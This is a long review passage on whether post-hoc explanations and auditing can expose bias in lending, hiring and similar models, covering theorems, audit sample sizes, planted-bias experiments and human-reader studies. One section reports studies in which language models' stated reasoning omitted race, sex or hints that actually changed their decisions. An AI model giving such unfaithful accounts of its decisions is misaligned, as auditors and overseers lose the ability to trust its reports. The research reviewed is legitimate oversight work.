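Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, approach the problem more generally. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees, and keep those that would have made the same decision about this person. They then remove the models that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the number of patterns of predictions the models can produce for other people. Otherwise, the explanation rules out nothing about how the model treats any finite sample of other people.

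By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. The same is true of anchors, which are rules such as "lives in district A and earns less than 45,000 euros" for which the model gives the same decision in a stated share of the cases the rule covers. An anchor with a share of 100% is an exception. It is informative even for trees of any depth, because the recipient knows the decision for everyone the rule covers.

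A counterfactual reveals more if it is guaranteed to be the closest one. The guarantee means that everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant, so it gives information about other people. Without the guarantee, a counterfactual reveals only the decision at a single point. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs search by rules of thumb and cannot give the guarantee.

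Providing more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. They also hold when a company has the best intentions and computes everything exactly, so the problem goes beyond the conflict of interest that worried Bordt and colleagues.

The definition is strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if the recipient can use it to exclude some pattern of predictions with certainty. A SHAP chart might make some models far less likely than others without excluding any pattern, and Günther and colleagues leave that kind of evidence to future research. The definition is also lenient, since an explanation that excludes very little still counts. Günther and colleagues regard local explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs, but object to them where people need reliable conclusions.

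### Checking explanations against decisions

Outsiders who hold many explanations could try to check them against each other. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many they would need. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of customers who pool their letters. It has a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received, but can't choose the cases or look inside the model.

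An explanation in this framework consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions inside that region. At the invented bank, the region might be "residents of district A who earn less than 45,000 euros" and the rule "refused". The auditor finds the other people in the sample who fall in the region and counts how many got a decision that contradicts the rule. If the true share of contradictions reaches a threshold the auditor chose beforehand, say 10%, the explanation has failed. The auditor has to estimate how many people received failed explanations.

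Passing this check is a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead. The check is also only one measure of faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that existing measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation, so an auditor has to decide before starting which comparisons matter.

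The difficulty of checking explanations depends on locality, the share of the population inside the smallest region that any of the explanations uses. If the bank's region covers a quarter of all applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about 250 people who can be used to check the explanation. If it covers one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody from the region except the person who received the explanation.

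Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved a lower and an upper bound. Write λ for the locality and ε for the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor accepts. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

For an upper bound, they give a method that succeeds with a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ, with further factors that depend on the accuracy the auditor wants. Both bounds grow as the regions shrink.

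To show how small the regions can be, they describe data spread evenly over three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Suppose somebody explains a decision on the outer sphere with a linear rule inside a ball. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. Putting that share into the lower bound, with ε = 0.01, gives these figures:

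| Inputs | Share of people in the region, at most | Sample that is still too small |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 84,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 2.1 billion |

Each extra input multiplies the sample size by about 2.7. The table illustrates this growth but is not a forecast for any real audit, because it combines a bound proved for box-shaped regions with an example about balls.

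Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers and campaign groups without access to the model can never guarantee that it deserves trust, and that the only solution is an auditor with more access. But they make two exceptions that matter for lending. They expect anchors to be auditable on tables with few inputs, and their framework does not cover SHAP, which has no clear region to check.

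*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result in a different way. It establishes exactly when someone can learn the average decision in each person's neighbourhood, which checking an anchor involves. This is difficult when there are many small, separate neighbourhoods. It can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely, because the average also depends on how many people of each kind are in the neighbourhood. An auditor with white-box access may therefore still need data about the applicants.

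### Explanations from a company that answers remotely

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a dishonest company that customers can reach only over a network. It compares the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The person turned away can confirm that their shoes are white, but not that the club refuses everyone in white shoes. For any single decision, there is an innocent rule that would have led to it, so one explanation supplied remotely can't rule out discrimination.

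Several queries can expose the company. If its decisions depend on a forbidden input, there must be two possible customers who are identical in every permitted respect but get different decisions, and finding such a pair proves the dependence. A search that finds no such pair proves little unless it covers every possible customer, which is impossible with a realistic number of inputs.

The practical burden was much lighter in their experiment. They trained 30 neural networks on German credit records with 24 inputs and treated four of these as discriminatory: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then swapped these details between real profiles and counted how often the decision changed. They estimated that a tester who changed all four inputs at once would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident that no contradiction existed, while one who changed only sex and marital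 status would need 2,555. These estimates assume that the model's decisions change as often as they did in the experiment, and that the company doesn't block customers who send hundreds of applications.

The tester in this experiment compares decisions and doesn't need the explanations. Anti-discrimination groups test nightclubs the same way, by sending people who differ only in the characteristic at issue. This kind of test can't detect a proxy, as with the invented bank.

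### Honest explanations can shorten an audit

The results differ if the company tells the truth. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, analyse an auditor who chooses the queries and receives a truthful decision and explanation for each. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses but not its details, and wants to learn whether changing one input while holding everything else fixed ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor could submit random pairs of queries that differ only in that input until one pair produces different decisions.

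The savings depend on both the model and the explanation.

| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case | Queries in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Closest counterfactual | 1 | Not needed, since 1 always suffices |
| Linear | Anchor | About as many as without explanations | Less than half as many on census income data |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Proportional to the number of branching points and end points | 17 to 54 on credit data, for trees with 234 to 1,030 such points |

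A single counterfactual is enough for a linear model because the shortest path across the boundary between refusal and approval runs in the direction of the weights. The geometrically closest counterfactual therefore changes every input that has any weight, at least slightly. For the refused applicant at the invented bank, it combines an income of about 41,500 euros with a district value of 0.77, where 1 means district A and 0 means anywhere else. No real address has a value of 0.77, but the change from 1 reveals that the district counts.

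A real refusal letter would mention an income of 45,000 euros but not the district. An auditor who applied the one-query method to that letter would wrongly conclude that the district had no effect. Wachter and colleagues favoured counterfactuals that change few inputs because people find them easier to use, but such counterfactuals lack the property the auditor needs.

In the worst case, anchors are little help to an auditor, because a truthful anchor might cover only people whose decisions the auditor could already have predicted. Typical anchors are more informative. With decision trees, the auditor may in the worst case have to explore the whole tree, but in the experiments the relevant input usually turned up early. On the credit data, where that input was sex, random testing took an average of 176 to 905 queries, compared with 17 to 54 with explanations.

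These are good results for models that are secret but simple. The path through a decision tree is part of the model's actual rule, so it avoids the inaccuracy of a post-hoc approximation. Yadav and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for neural networks. A positive answer shows only that the input sometimes matters, so an auditor would still have to find out how often, for whom and with what justification.

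The savings depend on the company being honest. If it answers every query with a model other than its real one, the auditor cannot tell, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party who answers instead. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are doubtful, the auditor can test an anchor by sampling people inside it. By the formula Yadav and colleagues use, 738 such people are enough to estimate the share who get the stated decision to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many inputs the model has. This is far fewer than the billions in the earlier table because the auditor chooses the cases, but the auditor must be able to construct realistic people inside the region. Even so, Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking anchors can take more queries than ignoring them and testing random pairs, and they recommend random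 pairs when the company is likely to lie.

### An ordinary credit model

If a lender uses a logistic regression to score people on 30 inputs from application forms and credit records, most of the impossibility results matter little. The model's score is a weighted sum, so a few truthfully reported SHAP explanations of that score, along with each input's average, are enough to recover the weights. If inputs overlap or are correlated, the ranking of their importance can still change from one version of the model to the next.

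Boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, are harder to judge. A sum of 500 trees, each up to six splits deep, is equivalent to one tree up to 3,000 splits deep. Because this depth is limited, SHAP is formally informative under the theorem of Günther and colleagues. But their proof relies on a sample with more people than the tree could have end points, here up to 2^3,000, so the guarantee has no practical use. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not help to judge this lender's model either, because it proves that misleading cases exist among flexible models but not how common they are among models trained in the normal way on real repayment data.

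A lender can make a counterfactual explanation more informative by also guaranteeing a property of its model. If the score never falls as income rises, "you would have been approved on 45,000 euros" implies that an otherwise identical applicant on 60,000 would also be approved. Without the guarantee, the explanation doesn't support that conclusion. Verifying the guarantee requires access to the model and enough expertise to test a mathematical property, but a regulator could reasonably demand the guarantee alongside the explanation.

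An auditor may still be able to check the lender's explanations even with 30 inputs. The required sample is 2.1 billion because the regions behind that figure contain almost nobody. If each explanation came with a region covering 5% of applicants, 10,000 past decisions would include about 500 cases to check it against. LIME and SHAP charts don't normally state a region, so the auditor would have to insist on one.

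These limits do not apply to tests of outcomes, because the sample size needed to measure a gap in approval rates does not grow with the number of inputs.

The worst case is a greater concern when whoever chose the model wanted to deceive. A lender that trained only for accuracy has no particular reason to end up with one of the misleading models, and its explanations may be decent clues to what the model does. But a lender with something to hide can search for a misleading model, and the encouraging averages in *XAudit* don't apply to such a model because they come from models that nobody designed to deceive.

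## Tests of explanations on models whose bias was known

To test how explanations perform outside the worst cases covered by the theorems, researchers build a model with a bias they chose, or measure a model's bias another way, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. A useful method has to indicate bias in the biased model but not in an unbiased one, because an auditor would learn nothing from a warning that appeared for every model.

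The results below come from fairly favourable conditions, since in most of these tests nobody is trying to hide anything. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a company can make its explanations look innocent while its model discriminates.

### Planted signals in image models

For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of the hand. They pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty class, so that a model could recognise the class by the tag and ignore the bones. They then added the tag to other X-rays, and counted a model as biased if this moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class, and as clean if no planted signal moved more than 10%. They also planted a striped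 pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

Four attribution methods produced maps of the pixels that mattered to each model's output. A perfect map of a model that relied on the tag would highlight only the tag. The simplest method measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and the table shows how closely its maps resembled the perfect map. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and two random images score close to 0.

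| Images containing the tag | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as much when the model did not rely on it as when it did. On the dog photographs, they highlighted it slightly more when the model did not rely on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred-background bias, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

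An examiner who has never heard of the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of biased and clean models on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert the examiner. They state this more firmly than their scores support. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly the level they classify as weak, so the maps did differ. But only someone with a clean model for comparison could see the difference. When Adebayo and colleagues showed explanations to people who had not been warned about the signals, no method led those people to reject the biased model conclusively.

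Another method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain signs of bias that people overlook. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models on simple images of shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 60 models. Its accuracy ranged from 71% to 89%, depending on the signal and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

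Human readers often could not see the signs. The classifier had to learn to find them from 140 models that the researchers had already labeled biased or clean, all with the same planted signal. An auditor examining one lender has no such collection and would need considerable skill and computing power to build one.

Unlike an X-ray, a loan file has labeled columns, and discrimination law lists characteristics to check. An auditor checking whether a model uses sex directly therefore knows what to look for, like someone who has been told about the tag on the X-rays. A proxy spread over a dozen inputs is more like the blur, and these experiments give little reason to expect an attribution method to find it.

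### Methods that disagree about the same decision

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examined whether different methods explain the same decision in the same way. Nobody had planted a bias in the models, but an auditor can check for agreement without knowing which explanation is right. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods contradict each other. One interviewee described a refused loan where one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against refusing.

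The researchers then ran six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One covered 4,937 defendants, each described by seven inputs and labelled high or low risk according to their COMPAS score. For a neural network trained on these data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on the German credit data, which have more inputs, and was at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression. When the methods ranked the words in news articles, most pairs agreed on the word in fewer than one in ten of the top places.

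Some of the apparent agreement between methods arose because there were so few inputs to choose from. In the defendant data, the researchers compared the five inputs that each method ranked as most important. Any two sets of five chosen from seven inputs share at least three, and two sets drawn at random share 71% of their inputs on average.

Some of the disagreement was harmless. At the invented bank, LIME's coefficients are +2 for income and −3 for district A, so anyone who reads them as a ranking puts the district first. For a resident of district A who earns 60,000 euros, SHAP gives +4 for income and −1.5 for the district, which puts income first. An auditor who knows how each method works can reconcile the rankings. But in most responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or admitted they had no way of choosing.

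*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also makes agreement between explanation methods look less reassuring. It proposes training models so that the methods agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting the developer controls. An auditor can't treat agreement as independent confirmation if the developer can adjust it.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) traces part of the problem to the explanation methods. It tested six attribution methods on text classifiers and found that the methods were systematically biased towards certain words and positions. A more modern classifier did not necessarily reduce these biases, and in some cases one grew as the other shrank. A method biased towards the start of a text would tend to highlight the name at the top of a CV whether or not the model had used it.

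### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An explanation method can be accurate on average but poor for a particular group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations reproduced the decisions of neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets. The worst case was a neural network predicting who would pass the American bar exam, for which the faithfulness of the explanation method LIME was 21.4 percentage points lower for one racial group than its average.

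They also proved how such differences affect a comparison between groups. If "error" means the explanation's prediction minus the model's, then

gap shown by the explanation = gap in the model + (average error for group A − average error for group B)

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a gap of 15 points. An explanatory model reproduces every decision about the men but predicts approval for ten women the bank refused. It matches the bank's decision in 190 of 200 cases, so its developer can call it 95% faithful, yet it shows a gap of only 5 points.

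Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this formula, so the most alarming figures are not always the ones that matter for judging a gap. These are the results for LIME on the neural networks, in percentage points, averaged over pairs where there were more than two groups:

| Prediction and groups compared | Difference in faithfulness | Difference in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 20.6 | 0.8 |
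| Passing the bar exam, by race | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 | 1.1 |

On the income data, someone who used LIME's approximations to estimate the demographic parity gap would have been wrong by less than one point. For individuals, though, the 20.6-point gap in faithfulness between the sexes is serious, because one sex was much more likely to get explanations that didn't match their decisions. That sex was men. The group with worse explanations scored 6.9 points below the overall average, which is possible only if it made up about two thirds of the sample, as men do in this dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the worst explanations is not always the minority.

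SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the inputs, because the amounts it assigns to them always add up to the model's output, even if the way it divides that output is uninformative. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted SHAP to a few inputs to make its explanations easier to read. Retraining LIME to concentrate on its mistakes reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but balancing the groups in the training data of a tree-based explanation mostly did not help.

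### Where attributions did find a bias

Some of the best results for attributions come from hate speech detection, where a classifier may flag a harmless post because it mentions a minority. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that attributions were effective at identifying individual biased predictions, and more so than a language model asked to judge the predictions. They remained effective after developers had used explanations to reduce the bias during training. But they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, which is closer to what a regulator or buyer needs.

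The success is consistent with the earlier results, since an examiner of hate speech classifiers knows which words to watch. Similarly, the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues showed that a network used race, which was one of its inputs.

Explanations may also reveal unfairness that outcome tests miss. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The bank approves both, but its model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. A comparison of approval rates would not detect this difference. Popoola and Sheppard nevertheless hold that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a decision process is fair, so such a pattern in the explanations would be a reason to investigate rather than a finding of unfairness.

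### The reasons that language models give

Employers now also use large language models to screen applicants, and these models can write out reasons for their decisions. The text a model produces before its answer is called its chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model decided, and an accurate record would be far more useful to an auditor than a SHAP chart. Researchers test its accuracy by changing one detail of an application, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

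*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs, varying only the signals of race and sex. Every model was instructed not to discriminate. In a simple set-up the instruction worked, and the measured bias was close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

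The researchers searched the models' reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 CVs, but the reasoning never acknowledged the signal, so an auditor reading it would have found no sign of bias. Some of the 63 changes may have been chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. Finding no acknowledgments in 63 cases is also statistically compatible with a true acknowledgment rate of nearly 5%.

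Models mention influences more often in other settings. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Across 10,276 changed answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as stolen from the answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was that the model itself had given the same answer before. Model size explained little of the difference between models.

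These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the newer test, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Access to the reasoning matters even more. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A rejected applicant would normally see only the final answer, so an auditor needs access to the full trace.

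Even if a model acknowledges an influence only occasionally, those mentions can still help an auditor who reads many cases. If the model mentions the influence a quarter of the time, and the cases are independent, there is a 94% chance of at least one mention in ten influenced decisions. But as the hiring experiment shows, an auditor who finds no mention can't conclude that there was no influence.

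### Newer measurements on loans, admissions and pay

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. If the changes are clearly more frequent in one direction, and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the changed cases, the program reports a hidden influence.

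The researchers applied this method to seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points, an influence that a test limited to race and sex would have missed. This result doesn't settle whether a lender may consider tone, and the researchers treat such findings as leads for an audit.

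The researchers also tested the program on planted biases. They instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and either to hide or to state the bias in its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an acknowledgment of the bias.

Grok 4.1 Fast's output mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' did, but in loan decisions it sometimes called them irrelevant. The program counts that as an acknowledgment, so it can clear a model that was influenced by a detail its output dismissed.

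*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared the salaries that models estimated for job candidates with the recommendations they wrote. The researchers gave five somewhat older models 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of sex and ethnicity. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by between 1% and 2.8%. Part of this gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "empathetic" for women, so they repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. The same change rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the written recommendation. The study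 did not check whether the recommendations acknowledged the candidate's sex, but an auditor who judged bias by the tone of the recommendations would have missed much of the effect on estimated salaries.

The bias favored men here, but it favored women in the two earlier hiring studies, which measured interviews instead of pay. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which varied only the names on paired CVs, found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models. An employer that updates its model therefore can't rely on tests of the old one, even to know which group is at a disadvantage.

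### Finding the bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success with the models' internal activations than with their stated reasons. They ran each model on short invented texts about people of different races and sexes and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race or sex inside the model. While the model screened real CVs, they replaced each activation v with

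v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit gives every applicant the same neutral value on that one measure and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

In the four open models tested, this cut the bias to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only signal of race in the CV was membership of a college's alumni network, with the college historically Black in one version and mostly white in the other. That is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, which neither their stated reasons nor a search for the word "race" in the input would have revealed. It also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

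This is a stronger result than any attribution study produced, but it requires white-box access and someone who can work with activations. The researchers also had to decide in advance to look for race and sex, and they treated each as having only two values. They had already found the bias by submitting paired CVs and counting the interviews, which requires only black-box access.

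## Experiments with people who are shown explanations

An explanation that contains evidence of bias is useless if the reader overlooks the evidence or doesn't act on it. To find out how often this happens, researchers show people a model's decisions with or without explanations, then ask them to rate the model's fairness or to make the decisions themselves. Most participants are crowd workers, members of the public who do short paid tasks online. They resemble refused applicants more than professional auditors.

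Giving reasons can be enough to make a decision seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) found this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, which reports experiments with 4,250 participants and three scenarios of public decision-making. Giving reasons might therefore also make a welfare office that discriminates seem fairer than it is.

### Irrelevant information about a discriminatory model

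In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested an extreme model, which predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7% of the time.

Despite that figure, the model is less accurate than a rule that passes everyone. Since 94.8% of the 20,000 candidates passed, that rule is wrong about roughly 1,040 of them, while the model is wrong about 1,260. The model avoids the rule's error for each Black man who failed but adds an error for each who passed, and about 220 more of them passed than failed.

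The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction in view. One group of 28 saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that the model came from a well-known university. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it showed which inputs the model used. The similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

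The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. It also agreed more often when the model was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%), and its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information (42.9%) mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Three of the 83 participants partly identified the inputs that mattered, and nobody fully identified the rule.

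The groups were small, so a share of 12 in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 61%. The evidence that extra information made the model seem fairer is also weaker than the evidence that it increased agreement and trust. On three of the four fairness questions, the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Only the rating of fairness across races clearly differed, at 3.9 out of 7 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in both of the other groups.

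Correll and colleagues left out scores for the importance of each input because these would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender, so the experiment did not test LIME or SHAP. Their result shows that a company that chooses what to display can win trust without displaying anything false.

### Noticing a bias and correcting it

People do better when the explanation states the problem. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 crowd workers to rate the fairness of predictions about reoffending. The researchers trained one model on the raw COMPAS data and another on data processed to reduce racial bias. The processing changed the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036, close to zero, and left accuracy at about 67%.

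Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the model in general, by listing the weight of each input or by giving the reoffending rates of different groups in the training data. The other two concerned the individual defendant. One cited similar past cases, and the other was a counterfactual, which could state that the defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white.

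Participants rated the less biased model as fairer. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed with the defendant's race, and explanations of individual cases exposed this difference better than general ones. The counterfactual explanation was the most effective, but only among participants who already believed that using race was unfair. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral input rated the biased model no lower than the less biased one. An auditor who works to a stated standard can't let the result depend on personal opinion.

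Dodge and colleagues also made the problem easy to encounter. Changing the defendant's race altered the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, but they showed each participant six cases, two of which were of this kind. A random set of six would have had about a one in eight chance of including even one such case.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. Their 350 participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with a prediction from a model that the researchers had biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's college and counted women's colleges against them. For every ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would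 repay, a women-to-men ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

The table shows how the chart changed the results before anyone mentioned fairness to the participants. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Effect of adding the chart | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89* | +0.11 |
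| Share of women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Share of men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

When the model used gender directly, the chart helped people see that the model was unfair, yet they accepted fewer women than people without the chart did. When the model used the applicant's college as a proxy for gender, people did not notice the bias and still accepted fewer women. Some participants came to judge the colleges as the model did. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

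The chart also made the participants' predictions slightly more accurate, by about 4 points with gender and 2 with college. The researchers had invented the applicants' genders and assigned them so that women repaid less often, so this gain does not justify the model. It illustrates how a reviewer whose employer rewards accuracy on past data can learn to repeat the bias in those data.

After ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed a common legal test, which requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other's. Some of those with the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had the chart and both disclosures, the share of women accepted rose by 10 points and the ratio of acceptance rates by 0.16. Part of the improvement may have come from the survey questions about fairness that participants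 had also just answered. The final ratio was only 0.03 higher than among people who had neither charts nor disclosures, a difference that could be chance, so the disclosures did little more than offset the harm done by the charts.

Even then, some people deferred to the model. One participant commented that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

### The same recommendations with different explanations

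In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) varied the explanation and kept the recommendations the same. They recruited 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography and was right on eight and wrong on six. All six errors matched gender stereotypes. The system labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

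One group saw no explanation. For the other two groups, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the recommendation, but the two groups saw explanations of different models. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict a person's gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The two models made the same recommendation for each of the 14 biographies.

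People who saw gendered words considered the system less fair and overrode it more often. The override rates of the two groups with explanations differed by 4.5 percentage points, or less than one override per person over 14 biographies, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* The extra overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation improved accuracy over having none.

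The gendered words prompted people to reverse stereotyped recommendations whether or not they were wrong. Of the six women whom the system called teachers, three were teachers. A participant who overrode these recommendations without knowing which were wrong would, on average, create one error for every error corrected. The reversals still narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women, partly because people made new mistakes about women teachers. Job-related words led people to accept more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap widened.

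Whether the explanation made decisions fairer therefore depended on which words it highlighted, even though the recommendations were identical. This experimental result supports Bordt and colleagues' concern about letting a company choose among models that make the same decisions. A company that chooses the model with the more respectable inputs can expect fewer challenges. The problem was not that the explanations were false. Schoeffer and colleagues used simple models so that the highlighted words would accurately reflect how the models worked, and the studies of reoffending and small loans also used simple models.

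### Readable models and unusual cases

Showing people a model's actual rule does not necessarily make them better at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight inputs, and people saw either its weights or only its prediction.

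People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found a similar limit when they asked 1,000 participants to work through models that researchers usually regard as readable. Accuracy fell as the number of operations increased.

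To test whether people could catch a serious mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual this combination was, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

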